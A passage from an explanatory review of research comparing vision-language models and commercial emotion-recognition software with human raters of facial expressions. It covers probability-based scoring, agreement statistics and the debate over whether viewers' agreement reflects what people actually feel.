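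The six runs at chance came from models made by six different companies, and it would be surprising if none of these models' ratings reflected the faces at all. A technical fault, such as saving replies under the wrong portraits, would also produce scores this close to zero. Whatever the cause, these runs are poor evidence of how well the models recognize expressions.

### One yes/no question per emotion

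Hallmen and colleagues then tested eleven other vision-language models, using the same portraits, expert ratings and weighted kappa. They needed models that anyone can download and run, because the method uses probabilities from inside the model. These models are small by current standards, with 1.3 to 14 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training).

Instead of requesting a list, they asked forty separate questions about each portrait, in the form "Does this face express X?" A language model writes by calculating a probability for every possible next piece of text. Hallmen and colleagues did not let the model write anything. They read off the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as the next word and calculated

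P(yes) = probability of "yes" ÷ (probability of "yes" + probability of "no")

For example, the four experts rated the elation in one portrait 0, 1, 4 and 4. Gemma-4-12B listed ten emotions for this face but not elation, which therefore counted as 0. Its P(yes) for elation was only 0.011, so it would also have answered "no" if asked directly. But 0.011 was higher than its P(yes) for elation on 84 per cent of the portraits, so the model had picked up some sign of elation that its written list left out.

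### From probabilities to a scale of 0 to 7

The experts' ratings run from 0 to 7 and the probabilities from 0 to 1, so Hallmen and colleagues converted the probabilities by rank. For each emotion, they sorted the portraits from the lowest P(yes) to the highest, then assigned ratings in the same proportions as the experts had. Multiplying the probabilities by seven would have turned 0.011 into 0 and penalised models that rarely give high probabilities.

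The experts rated surprise above zero 13 per cent of the time. The 87 per cent of portraits with the lowest P(yes) for surprise therefore get a 0, and the rest get ratings from 1 to 7, with higher ratings for higher probabilities. The experts rated gratitude above zero 28 per cent of the time, so the 28 per cent of portraits with the highest P(yes) for gratitude get a rating above zero. The face in the example above is one of them, because Gemma's P(yes) for gratitude was higher for it than for 92 per cent of portraits.

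A conversion based on all the portraits would use the same expert ratings that the model is then scored against. To avoid this, Hallmen and colleagues derived the conversion from half of the portraits and applied it to the other half, then swapped the halves. They repeated this with 20 random splits and averaged the results.

The team converted written ratings in the same way. It also gave written answers an advantage by trying two prompts per model and keeping the better result, and by excluding replies its software could not read.

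| Compared with an individual expert | Five most reliable emotions | All forty emotions |
|---|---|---|
| A second expert | 0.468 | 0.202 |
| Eleven models, written ratings (average) | 0.425 | 0.135 |
| Eleven models, P(yes) (average) | 0.553 | every model above 0.202 |
| EmpathicInsight-Face Small | 0.555 | 0.239 |
| EmpathicInsight-Face Large | 0.539 | 0.267 |
| Average of three other experts | 0.563 | 0.263 |

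With written ratings, only two of the eleven models agreed with an individual expert significantly better than a second expert did, and six did significantly worse. With P(yes), all eleven did significantly better than the second expert, with scores from 0.513 to 0.592. Anger was the only one of the five emotions for which the models' average score (0.458) was lower than the score between two experts (0.468).

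Three of the models also scored significantly higher than the smaller EmpathicInsight-Face on the five emotions, and six scored higher than the larger one, although none had been trained on the benchmark's data. Hallmen and colleagues further trained eight models on about 19,000 of the benchmark's yes/no questions, but this made no significant difference to six of them.

### Where the improvement comes from

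The new method queries one emotion at a time and uses a probability instead of a written answer. To separate the effects of these two changes, Hallmen and colleagues asked for a single digit from 0 to 7 for each emotion on 500 of the portraits. Two experts had a kappa of 0.454 on these portraits.

| How the model answers | Weighted kappa on 500 portraits |
|---|---|
| Writes one list of ratings | about 0.41 |
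| Writes one digit per emotion | 0.472 |
| Average of the digits, weighted by their probabilities | 0.521 |
| P(yes) | 0.527 |

The improvement comes about equally from asking separate questions and from using probabilities. Asking for yes or no instead of a digit makes no clear difference.

Probabilities help partly because they make finer distinctions. Most written ratings are 0, so thousands of portraits tie, while P(yes) can rank them all. When Hallmen and colleagues rounded P(yes) until it had as many ties as the written ratings, its score on the full set fell from 0.553 to 0.478. This was still higher than the written ratings' 0.425, so P(yes) also ranks the portraits more accurately. When they reduced P(yes) to yes or no with a cutoff of 0.5, the score dropped to 0.362.

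*Don't Ask* (2026) found a similar effect when language models rated various qualities from 0 to 9. The models' most probable digit was nearly always one of a few values, while the probability-weighted average varied much more between answers.

Asking a model to write its list several times is not a good substitute. Hallmen and colleagues averaged sixteen written replies per portrait from each model, and the models scored 0.424, about the same as with their usual single reply.

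### One expert against a panel

A single expert's ratings are a noisy standard, as the scores from 0 to 7 for relief on one face showed earlier. The inequality between pairwise agreement and the best attainable score has a counterpart for graded ratings. A model that tracks what experts generally see can agree with each expert better than they agree with one another, so outperforming a second expert is a fairly undemanding test.

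Averaging several experts' ratings cancels out some of their individual quirks, which is why a panel of three scored an average of 0.563 against the fourth expert when each expert was left out in turn. The eleven models averaged 0.543 against the same fourth expert, with the conversion based on the same three experts' ratings.

Of the eleven models tested, only GLM-4.6V-Flash was significantly better than the panel, by 0.018. Six were significantly worse, and the other four did not differ significantly from the panel. With that many models, one small advantage could be due to chance. GLM-4.6V-Flash and InternVL3.5 also did better than the panel on all forty emotions, but that test used the same portraits and experts.

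*Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* (2021) suggests expressing a program's score as the smallest number of raters who together would do as well. If the experts' errors are independent, a panel of two would score about 0.54 here, so the average model performs about as well as two experts together when its ratings are read from P(yes).

The panel's score is not a ceiling either. By the square-root rule used earlier for AffectNet's valence ratings, a program that perfectly predicted the experts' shared judgment would score about √0.468, or 0.68, against a single expert. This estimate is rough because the experts are not interchangeable and weighted kappa behaves like a correlation only when both raters use the scale similarly. Even so, the best model, at 0.592, has considerable room to improve.

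A program's score looks worse when the program competes against a panel of people, but better when the panel provides the reference answer. *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (2026) describes a program that graded the same images as four people. The same set of program grades had a weighted kappa between 0.53 and 0.58 with each person, but 0.73 with their majority grade. Anyone who claims that a program matches experts should therefore specify both the human competitor and the reference answer.

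### Generated faces and real photographs

The graded results all come from generated portraits. Image generators and vision-language models both learn from captioned pictures, so the vision-language models may recognize an emotion such as elation more easily in a generated face than in a real one. Schuhmann and colleagues acknowledged in the first version of their paper that it was not fully established how well work on generated faces carries over to real images.

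Hallmen and colleagues tried their method on FACES, a set of 2,052 photographs of 171 people posing anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and a neutral face. The models either wrote one of the six words or answered a yes/no question about each expression. With the yes/no questions, the expression with the highest P(yes) counted as the answer. Using P(yes) raised average accuracy by only three percentage points. Six models improved significantly, three showed no clear change and two got worse.

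Even this small gain depended on the neutral faces. EmoNet-Face has no neutral category, so the team repeated the test without neutral faces. Excluding one model whose written answers were unreliable, average accuracy was then 1.8 points lower with P(yes) than with written answers.

FACES is a limited check because it has one correct expression per photograph and no public ratings from individual people. Only the top answer counts, so the finer distinctions that helped so much on EmoNet-Face do not raise the score. This test cannot establish whether the improvement would carry over to graded ratings of real faces.

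### Choices that affect the result

Hallmen and colleagues put the word "Answer:" at the start of each model's reply to a yes/no question. Without it, three of the eleven models start by writing out their reasoning, and the probability that their first word is "yes" or "no" is practically zero, so P(yes) would be a ratio of two tiny numbers. With it, "yes" and "no" together had an average probability of at least 80 per cent for every model.

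This is a weaker guarantee than some similar tests have. In *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (2026), where models rated summaries from 1 to 5, the five valid digits always had a combined probability of at least 99.97 per cent. A high combined probability also doesn't guarantee a good measurement. Without the added word, Gemma-3-4b gave "yes" and "no" a combined probability of 96.5 per cent, but its kappa was 0.139 lower than with it, which put the model below the experts.

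The conversion to the 0-to-7 scale matters more. When Hallmen and colleagues simply multiplied P(yes) by seven and rounded, the average fell to 0.415, and only two models were significantly better than a second expert. The claim that all eleven models beat a second expert therefore depends on a conversion that uses how often experts give each rating, information a second expert doesn't get. To check whether this was unfair, the team applied the same conversion to one expert's ratings. That expert's kappa with the others rose only to 0.476, and all eleven models were still significantly higher.

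The conversion also needs expert ratings for every emotion, so researchers can't use it on a new set of faces until experts have rated some of those faces.

The choice of five emotions is less of a problem. Hallmen and colleagues chose them before scoring any model, taking every emotion with an alpha of at least 0.30. Fear fell just short, at 0.298. Choosing emotions by how well these experts agreed could slightly inflate the human score, through the selection effect described in the previous section, but that would put the models at a disadvantage. Every model also beat a second expert on the other 35 emotions and on all forty. Results differed little across three wordings of the question, and all 33 combinations of model and wording scored above two experts.

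### What the benchmark's makers could reply

Schuhmann and colleagues could object that people who use these models see written answers. A therapy app that asks a model about a face may not have access to any probabilities. On this view, a model fails in a way that matters when it refuses, breaks the requested format or gives different ratings under different prompts. The 2025 paper presents the high failure rate as a finding and reports that results varied greatly with the prompt.

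This is a good defence of the narrower claim that the models were unreliable when asked in those ways, but it does not support the broader claim that general-purpose models lag behind in reading nuanced expressions. Written answers also improve with a better question, since models that wrote one digit per emotion scored 0.472 on the 500 portraits, slightly above two experts.

Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5-VL date from early 2025, before the benchmark appeared, and their versions with about four billion parameters scored 0.532 and 0.513 with P(yes). The comparison is therefore not unfair to the original verdict merely because some of the other eleven models are newer. However, Hallmen and colleagues did not run GPT-4o, Claude or the other commercial models from the 2025 test, so there is still no sound measurement of how well most of those models read the portraits.

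EmpathicInsight-Face performs fairly well in the re-measurement. Across all forty emotions, which the benchmark was designed to cover, only two of the eleven models were significantly better than its larger version. It also needs much less computation, because it processes each portrait once and applies forty small networks, while the yes/no method asks a model with billions of parameters forty questions about each portrait. A researcher with a million faces to rate might well choose EmpathicInsight-Face for that reason, even though a general model can rate them without special training.

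## Recordings judged by viewers, by software and by the people filmed

Most image sets have no record of what the people in them felt, but researchers who film volunteers in a laboratory can ask them. They can then compare viewers' judgments of a face with the software's and, in some cases, with what the person reported feeling. The results also matter for still images, because the commercial programs in these studies score each frame of a recording separately.

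### Fourteen collections of clips

Krumhuber, Küster and colleagues (2020), in *Human and machine validation of 14 databases of dynamic facial expressions*, tested people and software on clips from 14 collections published between 2000 and 2015. Nine collections contain posed expressions, and the other five show people reacting to films or tasks meant to provoke an emotion. The team randomly picked two clips for each of the six basic emotions in each collection. Two collections lacked some of the emotions, so the total was 162 clips, 108 posed and 54 spontaneous.

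The 124 viewers each watched half of the clips and divided 100 points of confidence for each clip among the six emotions, "other emotion" and "neutral". The software was FACET, a commercial program that scores every frame for each emotion. The researchers converted these scores to odds, added them up over the clip and took the emotion with the largest total as the program's answer. The reference answer was the emotion the collection's makers had assigned to the clip.

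Viewers were right 65.11 per cent of the time and FACET 65.43 per cent, averaged over 81 combinations of collection and emotion. The standard deviation was 26 points for viewers and 40 for FACET. Most of FACET's spread comes from its giving only two answers per combination, one per clip, so it could only score 0, 50 or 100 per cent. The viewers' figures average about 62 people per clip. Any single judge who was right 65 per cent of the time would have a standard deviation of about 34 points, even if all the clips were equally hard.

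The tie is also less exact than the decimal places make it look. The margin of error on the difference would be about 10 points either way if the two sets of scores were uncorrelated, and somewhat smaller if they were positively correlated. FACET also had a slightly easier task, because it chose among six emotions while viewers could also answer "neutral" or "other emotion".

FACET tied with the average viewer, but a group vote is harder to match. *A performance comparison of eight commercially available automatic classifiers* used the label chosen by most of its fourteen viewers as the human answer for each video. People did better overall than the eight programs, which included FACET and scored between 48 and 62 per cent.

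### Results by emotion

In the 14 collections, happiness was the easiest emotion to recognise, followed by disgust, surprise, sadness, anger and fear. Viewers mistook fear for surprise 28 per cent of the time, compared with 19 per cent for the FACET software. FACET mistook anger for disgust more often than viewers did (21 per cent against 10 per cent).

*Human Observers and Automated Assessment of Dynamic Emotional Facial Expressions* (Calvo, Fernández-Martín and colleagues, 2018) gives more detailed figures for posed faces. The researchers used morphing software to turn Karolinska photographs of 40 people into 240 clips, each changing from a neutral face to a full expression in about a second. Ninety-six students then chose one of six emotions for every clip.

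| Posed emotion | Viewers correct | Most common mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Happiness | 98.5% | Surprise, 1.0% |
| Surprise | 93.7% | Fear, 3.2% |
| Anger | 91.7% | Disgust, 3.6% |
| Sadness | 80.7% | Fear, 10.6% |
| Disgust | 77.8% | Anger, 13.4% |
| Fear | 68.6% | Surprise, 18.5% |

The students averaged 85 per cent, 20 percentage points above the viewers' average on the 14 collections. The clips were all posed, and the students could not choose "neutral" or "other emotion". Calvo and colleagues also excluded four people who scored below 50 per cent on at least three emotions, which raises the human average a little. FACET's classifications of the same clips correlated significantly with the students' answers.

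### Posed and spontaneous clips

Viewers and FACET both did better on posed clips than on spontaneous ones. Krumhuber and colleagues also tested FACET, but not viewers, on all 3,812 basic-emotion clips in the 14 collections. It was right on 70 per cent of posed clips and 45 per cent of spontaneous ones. Its accuracy on individual collections ranged from 97 per cent on two posed sets to 26 per cent on DynEmo, a spontaneous one.

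FACET scored 55.5 per cent overall on the full set, ten points lower than on the sample. Much of this drop occurred because spontaneous clips make up 57 per cent of the full set but only a third of the sample. With the sample's mix of clips, FACET would have scored about 62 per cent on the full set.

Posed expressions are easier to recognise partly because they are closer to the standard descriptions of the emotions. Krumhuber and colleagues scored how closely the muscle movements in each clip matched the description of its emotion, and posed clips scored much higher. This score explained about a quarter of the variation in whether the FACET software was right. Viewers rated the posed clips in the sample as more intense and less natural, and they recognised intense expressions better and natural-looking ones worse.

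However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of spontaneity, because people in the spontaneous clips tended to move their heads more and their faces filled less of the frame. The labels also differ. A posed clip's label records what the person tried to show, while a spontaneous clip's label may record only what somebody thought the person was showing. In UT-Dallas, one of the five spontaneous collections, the makers chose and labelled the emotional moments by their own judgement. A high score there means that a program agrees with the makers, who may have misread the person.

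### When equal scores hide different mistakes

A test that uses only intense expressions can miss a large difference in accuracy between people and software. *A performance comparison of eight commercially available automatic classifiers* describes an earlier experiment in which a forerunner of FACET recognised 89 per cent of intense, stereotyped expressions and people recognised 88 per cent. On subtle expressions, people recognised 79 per cent and the program 21 per cent.

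Krumhuber and colleagues compared which emotions viewers and FACET confused. They found a rank correlation of 0.71 between the two tables of answers, which they take as strong convergence. But their test statistic is consistent with a comparison of all 36 cells, including the six for correct answers. If those six cells are the largest in both tables, they alone would produce a correlation of about 0.4, even if the mistakes were unrelated. In that case, the correlation between the mistakes would be about 0.5.

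Similar tables also don't show that the judges failed on the same clips. Viewers and software could each call a fifth of fearful faces surprised without having a single one of those faces in common. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, developed a measure for this, called error consistency. It is Cohen's kappa applied to whether each judge was right or wrong:

observed overlap = (items both got right + items both got wrong) ÷ all items

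expected overlap = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

error consistency = (observed overlap − expected overlap) ÷ (1 − expected overlap)

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two judges' accuracies. In the table, each judge is right on 70 of 100 clips, so the expected overlap is 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58.

| | Same mistakes | Unrelated mistakes | No mistakes in common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 70 | 49 | 40 |
| Only one right | 0 | 42 | 60 |
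| Both wrong | 30 | 9 | 0 |
| Observed overlap | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.40 |
| Error consistency | 1.00 | 0.00 | −0.43 |

Geirhos and colleagues measured error consistency on pictures of objects. People tended to fail on the same pictures as other people, and neural networks on the same pictures as other networks. But between people and networks, consistency was close to zero for line drawings and for objects with a misleading surface texture. They conclude that people and networks probably use very different strategies. A high value would not prove that the strategies are similar, since different strategies can lead to the same mistakes. *LAION-C* (2025) reports values from 0.15 to 0.45 between people and more recent networks, also for pictures of objects.

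Wrong labels would complicate the use of error consistency on faces. Suppose 10 of 100 clips have a wrong label, and two judges each read 80 per cent of the other 90 correctly, with unrelated mistakes. Both judges also see the true expression in the 10 mislabelled clips, so both are marked wrong on them. Their error consistency is then 0.29, all of it due to the wrong labels.

Error consistency also ignores which wrong answer each judge gave. If a viewer calls a fearful face surprised and a program calls it disgusted, the two count as consistent. Pandey and colleagues looked at the wrong answers given for video clips with ten human votes each. On the clips where people disagreed, the vision-language model Qwen3-VL gave an answer other than the majority label 4,153 times. In 62 per cent of these cases, at least one of the ten annotators had chosen the model's answer.

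Some of these matches would occur by chance, because people and models often confuse the same pairs of emotions. To estimate how many, Pandey and colleagues shuffled the model's wrong answers among clips with the same majority label and the same number of majority votes. This preserved the model's overall pattern of errors but broke its link to individual clips, and matches fell to 43 per cent. Even on clips where nine of ten annotators agreed, the model's wrong answers matched the dissenter's label 45 per cent of the time, compared with 31 per cent after shuffling. The model was evidently responding to something in the individual clips that some people had also seen.

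### Which parts of a face people and networks use

Judges may make different mistakes because they rely on different parts of the face. In *Comparing Facial Expression Recognition in Humans and Machines*, Park and Wallraven (2021) showed students 280 blurred faces from AffectNet and let them click to reveal small circles until they could choose between two expressions. They usually uncovered the left eye, then the right eye and then the mouth, and often returned to the left eye on difficult faces. They most often mistook contempt for neutral, fear for surprise, anger for disgust and disgust for contempt.

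The networks in this study made similar confusions, with correlations between 0.80 and 0.93, though correct answers may again have raised these figures. Park and Wallraven report that people clearly outperformed the networks, scoring 83.9 per cent against 48 to 54 per cent. These scores don't show whether people or the networks recognise expressions better, because people had two options per face and the networks had eight. Guessing would score 50 per cent in the human task and 12.5 per cent in the networks' task. The faces people saw were also hand-picked as good examples of their category.

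Park and Wallraven also trained the networks further on the parts of the faces that people had uncovered, to teach them which parts to use. Accuracy fell by about six points, and the networks began to label faces "neutral" too often.

For *Unveiling the Human-like Similarities of Automatic Facial Expression Recognition* (2024), Gaya-Morey, Ramis-Guarinos and colleagues trained twelve networks on posed expressions and mapped which regions of the face affected the networks' answers. They compared these maps with the regions that should matter according to Friesen and Ekman's description of each expression. On average, the overlap was only 25 per cent of the combined area. The mouth mattered for every network and every expression.

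The team concludes that people and networks recognise expressions in largely different ways. That goes further than the evidence, because the study did not measure where people look. It compared the networks with a textbook account of how faces move, and viewers might not use all the facial regions in that account either.

When a picture shows only the eyes, a model and a person have to use the same region, but they can still make different mistakes. *GPT-4o reads the mind in the eyes* (2024) found that GPT-4o's wrong answers followed a more consistent pattern than people's. That is to be expected when one model is compared with many people, who each have their own habits.

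### What the filmed people reported feeling

All the scores so far depend on a pose or on a label chosen by someone other than the person filmed. *The emotion–facial expression link* (Tcherkassof and Dupré, 2020) used the person's own report instead. The recordings are from DynEmo, the collection on which FACET did worst. A hidden camera filmed volunteers as they sat alone at a computer, doing tasks such as watching commercials or testing faulty software. They then rated how strongly they had felt each of twelve emotions, and learned about the camera afterwards.

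A total of 1,383 students judged 232 of these videos, with an average of 29 viewers per video. They marked the moments when they saw an emotion and chose a label for each. Tcherkassof and Dupré pooled the viewers' answers into one emotion per video and also ran the videos through Affdex, another commercial program. The comparison with self-reports covers only about 144 videos, because many of the people filmed had given two or more emotions the same top rating.

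| Strongest reported emotion | Viewers matched | Affdex matched |
|---|---|---|
| Happiness | 35 of 72 | 32 of 72 |
| Surprise | 19 of 43 | 8 of 43 |
| Sadness | 1 of 12 | 2 of 13 |
| Anger | 3 of 7 | 0 of 7 |
| Fear | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| Disgust | 4 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| All | 43% | 30% |
| Kappa | 0.19 | 0.07 |

Half of these people reported happiness as their strongest emotion, so a program that always answered "happiness" would have scored 50 per cent, more than either the viewers or Affdex. Its kappa would have been zero, though, while the viewers' was 0.19, so they did get some information from the faces. Viewers and Affdex agreed on 35 per cent of the videos, with a kappa of 0.18, so the viewers agreed with the software about as well as they did with the reported feelings.

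Tcherkassof and Dupré suggest that people did better than Affdex because they could imagine a situation that would explain the face. That is possible, but the human answer also combined the judgments of about 29 people, which usually helps. Affdex may also have been a weak program, and the study tested no others.

The self-reports may also be wrong, because people gave them after the task and may have misremembered. The analysis used only the six basic emotions, although the volunteers had also rated pride, curiosity, boredom, shame, humiliation and disappointment. Someone who was very bored and slightly surprised would count as surprised, and viewers who saw boredom could not match that label. Low accuracy here therefore does not prove that the face showed nothing of what the person felt.

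In *I'm Not Mad, Just Focused* (2026), a more recent study of people working with a robot, a vision-language model's descriptions also matched observers' descriptions more closely than participants' reports of their own feelings. The average similarity in meaning was 0.86 with the observers' descriptions and 0.69 with the participants' reports. These figures come from separate experiments, so other differences between the experiments may explain some of the gap.

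### The objection that agreement is not accuracy

Viewers can all agree that a man looks angry when he is only concentrating. In that case, their agreement is evidence of a shared convention, and a program that matches their judgments has learned that convention. In *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019) reviewed the evidence for the common assumption that people can readily infer emotions from facial movements. They question whether the evidence is strong enough to justify how technology companies, schools and security agencies apply that assumption.

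The assumption holds only if people who feel an emotion usually make the expected face and rarely make it when they don't feel it. Tcherkassof and Dupré review experiments that count against both conditions. In one, people left a laboratory expecting a corridor and walked into an unfamiliar room with green walls and a red chair. Only 5 per cent showed the full expression of surprise, with wide eyes, raised eyebrows and an open mouth. At a bowling alley, players seldom smiled at the pins after a good throw but often smiled when they turned to their friends.

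Acted faces also vary when actors are given more than a single word as a prompt. In *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states*, actors posed in response to detailed scenarios covering 13 kinds of emotion. They portrayed only fear, happiness and surprise with even moderate consistency. Viewers also read a face differently when they saw the scenario. Barrett, one of the researchers, explains in Northeastern University's *You can’t determine emotion from someone’s facial movements* that people widen their eyes in anger as well as in surprise, and that others use the context to tell which it is.

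Cabitza, Campagner and Mattioli (2022) argue in *The unbearable (technical) unreliability of automated facial emotion recognition* that human agreement on facial expressions "crumbles into inconsistency" when many varied observers judge still images. If they are right, benchmarks lack even a shared convention to measure programs against.

To test this, they took 30 stills of five people from a stock video of an online class, in which a professor wakes a sleeping student and everyone is amused. They asked 198 master's students at the University of Milano-Bicocca to rate seven emotions in each still from 1 (absent) to 5 (very intense). About half of the students first watched the 28-second silent video. Another 51 students, who had all seen the video, rated five of the stills twice. The table gives Krippendorff's alpha for each comparison.

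| Ratings compared | Stills only | After watching the video | Same person, repeated stills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest emotion or emotions | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.41 |
| Enjoyment | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.62 |
| Sadness | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.69 |
| Anger | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.76 |
| Disgust | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.60 |
| Contempt | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.57 |
| Surprise | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.56 |
| Fear | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

Cabitza and colleagues use two common thresholds, treating data with an alpha below 0.67 as unusable and data above 0.80 as reliable. Agreement between students was below 0.67 on every measure. Watching the video first raised agreement slightly on most measures. The students' agreement with their own earlier ratings was higher, though it never reached 0.80.

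These results are a real problem for anyone who treats one person's rating of a still as the truth. They are weaker evidence that agreement collapses in large, mixed samples, because the students came from two courses at one university, so they were not very mixed, and there was no more uniform group to compare them with. A larger sample doesn't in itself lower alpha, which averages over pairs of ratings. Thirty stills from one half-minute video are also a narrow test. Agreement was highest for anger and fear, which is odd because those emotions hardly fit this cheerful scene and alpha is usually low for emotions that raters seldom see.

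Low agreement between individuals can also coexist with a stable group average. If the alpha between individuals is α, the reliability of the average of n raters is roughly

n × α ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × α)

For enjoyment, with an alpha of 0.44, the average of ten students' ratings would have a reliability of about 0.89. Another ten students from the same courses would probably give the stills much the same average ratings. This reliability does not answer the objection from Barrett and colleagues, since a stable average can still be wrong about what the person feels.

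### Uses that depend on how a face looks

Researchers who build benchmarks can reply that they only set out to predict how a face looks to people. Under this narrower claim, viewers' answers are the target, so a mismatch with what the filmed person felt doesn't count as an error. Pandey and colleagues take this position on their own video clips.

The reply holds for uses that depend on appearance. A photo agency may want to find pictures that look joyful, an animator may want to check that a character looks frightened, and a psychologist may need faces that most viewers will call angry. None of these uses depends on what anyone felt. The program must still have learned from viewers similar to the intended audience, because another group may read the same faces differently.

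Viewers' labels only partly support other uses. Cabitza and colleagues, for example, mention software that helps autistic people to recognise expressions. The labels could justify telling a user that most people would read a friend's face as annoyed, but no set of them can show that the friend is annoyed.

The reply does not cover uses that treat the output as a fact about the person. Cabitza and colleagues list several that companies or governments have tried or proposed, including judging job applicants, screening airline passengers, detecting anger in drivers and measuring customers' satisfaction. Each would need testing against something other than viewers' opinions, such as self-reports, later behaviour or the outcome the user cares about. Matching human annotators would not be enough, even if every annotator agreed. An employer with a program that perfectly predicted which applicants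 look nervous to interviewers would still not know who had been nervous or who could do the job.

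## Scoring a machine as one more annotator

Researchers who only want to predict how a face looks to people can treat the machine as one more annotator. They score each person against the others, then score the machine the same way on the same images. This gives a set of human scores to compare the machine with, instead of a single ceiling.

### Leave-one-out scoring

In leave-one-out scoring, a researcher sets one rater aside and uses the others as the reference. The rater's score on an image is the share of the others who gave the same label. The machine's score is the share of those same raters who gave the machine's label. The researcher averages both scores over the images, then repeats the process with each of the remaining raters set aside in turn. Here is an invented example with five raters and four images.

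| | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Image 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A | fear | anger | neutral | happiness |
| Rater B | fear | disgust | sadness | happiness |
| Rater C | fear | anger | neutral | happiness |
| Rater D | surprise | anger | sadness | happiness |
| Rater E | surprise | anger | sadness | surprise |
| Machine | fear | anger | sadness | surprise |

On image 2, rater B said disgust and the other four said anger, so B scores 0 and the machine scores 1. On image 4, B and three of the other raters said happiness, while the machine and the remaining rater said surprise, so B scores 0.75 and the machine scores 0.25. They tie at 0.5 on the other two images.

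| Rater set aside | Rater's average | Machine's average against the same four people |
|---|---|---|
| A | 56% | 56% |
| B | 44% | 56% |
| C | 56% | 56% |
| D | 56% | 56% |
| E | 38% | 50% |
| Average | 50% | 55% |

The machine scores the same as three raters and higher than two. The raters' average of 50 per cent is their pairwise agreement, so the earlier inequality still applies, and a machine that always gave the most common label would average 70 per cent. Leave-one-out scoring adds a comparison with each rater, which the published NimStim figures do not allow.

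Leaving out the rater being scored keeps the comparison fair. If the reference were the majority label of all five people, each rater's own label would count towards it, and the raters' average would rise to 70 per cent. The machine would score 75 per cent, although its labels would not count towards the reference.

For graded ratings, one rater is usually set aside and the average of the others is the reference. Hallmen and colleagues did the reverse with EmoNet-Face's four experts. They used the expert they set aside as the reference, and compared both the model and the average of the other three experts with that expert's ratings.

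### The alternative annotator test

Leave-one-out scores alone do not show whether a machine's lead is due to chance, or how good it must be before it can do a person's job. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, built a statistical test on them to decide whether a language model may stand in for human annotators. For each rater, it starts with two shares:

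machine's advantage = images on which the machine scores at least as high as the rater ÷ images the rater labelled

rater's advantage = images on which the rater scores at least as high as the machine ÷ images the rater labelled

Ties count towards both advantages. In the example, the machine and rater B each do better on one image and tie on two, so each has an advantage of 0.75. Against rater E, the machine's advantage is 1 and E's is 0.75.

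A t-test then checks, for each rater, whether the machine's advantage is significantly greater than the rater's advantage minus an allowance, ε. If it is, the machine wins against that rater. Because there are several tests, a correction limits the expected share of wins that are false. The machine passes if it wins against at least half of the raters.

The allowance, ε, reflects the higher cost of human annotators. Calderon and colleagues set it at 0.1 for crowd workers, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.2 for experts. A machine with an advantage of 0.70 against an expert's 0.80 would therefore pass, given enough images, although the expert does better. The allowance makes sense for someone deciding whether to hire another expert, but a claim that the machine reads faces better than people do would require an ε of zero.

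The allowance also reduces the number of images the test needs, because it is much easier to show that a machine isn't 20 points worse than a person than to show that it is slightly better. Calderon and colleagues recommend at least three annotators and 50 to 100 items, or 100 to 150 when ε is 0.1.

Six models were tested on ten collections, and at least one model passed on nine of them. Most of the collections were text, and none was about facial expressions. The closest was a set of skin photographs that six annotators had scored for signs of melanoma. On that set, Gemini 1.5 Pro won against all six annotators and GPT-4o against none. Their correlations with the annotators' scores were 0.73 and 0.67, so a pass-or-fail result can make two similar models look very different.

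To compare models, Calderon and colleagues prefer the machine's advantage averaged over all raters. In the example this is 0.80, only slightly above the raters' average advantage over the machine, which is 0.75. Most of both figures comes from ties. The average is still useful when each person has labelled too few items for a separate test. *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) used it for this reason, with 288 annotators who had each judged ten pairs of texts.

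Calderon and colleagues prove that a machine that always gives the majority label has an average advantage of exactly 1, the highest possible score, however much people disagree. But heavy disagreement makes the remaining raters a noisy standard, which makes the test harder for any machine to pass. A failure on ambiguous faces may therefore have more to do with the raters than with the machine.

Rare labels cause a different problem. When most items get the same rating, a machine that nearly always gives that rating will usually be close to people without distinguishing one item from another. On a collection of rated text summaries, Mistral had the highest average advantage of the six models, at 0.62, even though its ratings had a correlation of only 0.12 with people's. GPT-4o had a correlation of 0.54 and an advantage of 0.48. Calderon and colleagues attribute this partly to imbalance in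 the ratings. EmoNet-Face has the same imbalance, so anyone who applied the test there would need to correct for it.

### Scoring against all the votes

Leave-one-out scoring still expects one answer per image. A machine that gives a probability for each label can instead be compared with the label distribution. One simple measure is the total variation distance:

distance = ½ × Σ |pₖ − qₖ|

Here pₖ is the share of people who chose label k and qₖ is the share the machine predicts. The distance is 0 if the two distributions match exactly and 1 if they have no label in common.

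The votes for face 34791 were 50 per cent fear, 40 per cent surprise and 10 per cent happiness. Suppose a machine predicts 60 per cent fear, 30 per cent surprise and 10 per cent disgust. The prediction differs from the votes by 0.1 on each of the four labels, so the distance is ½ × 0.4, or 0.2. A prediction of 100 per cent fear has a distance of 0.5, compared with 0.6 for 100 per cent surprise and 1 for 100 per cent disgust.

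A single viewer who picks one label can't express doubt, so comparing that viewer's distance with the machine's would be unfair. A second group of viewers is a better human reference. If the votes for face 34791 matched the shares in the whole pool of possible annotators, then on average two groups of ten from that pool would differ by about 0.22, and a machine that predicted the pool's shares exactly would still differ from a group of ten by about 0.16. A distance of 0.2 on a face like this one is therefore close to the best that can be expected.

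Bryant, Deng and colleagues, in *Multi-Dimensional, Nuanced and Subjective*, applied the same idea to graded ratings. They had nine crowd workers rate each of 1,000 faces from the web collection ExpW for the six basic emotions, on a five-point scale from "not at all" to "extremely". They converted the answers to numbers from 0.1 to 0.9 and fitted a beta distribution, the flexible curve used earlier for image difficulty, to the ratings for each emotion on each face. Its mean shows how strong the emotion looks, and its width shows how much the raters differed.

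Bryant and colleagues used these curves to benchmark four publicly available algorithms on two measures. One is the distance between the algorithm's rating and the mean. The other is the cross-entropy, −log(probability of the algorithm's rating under the curve), which is higher when fewer people would give that rating.

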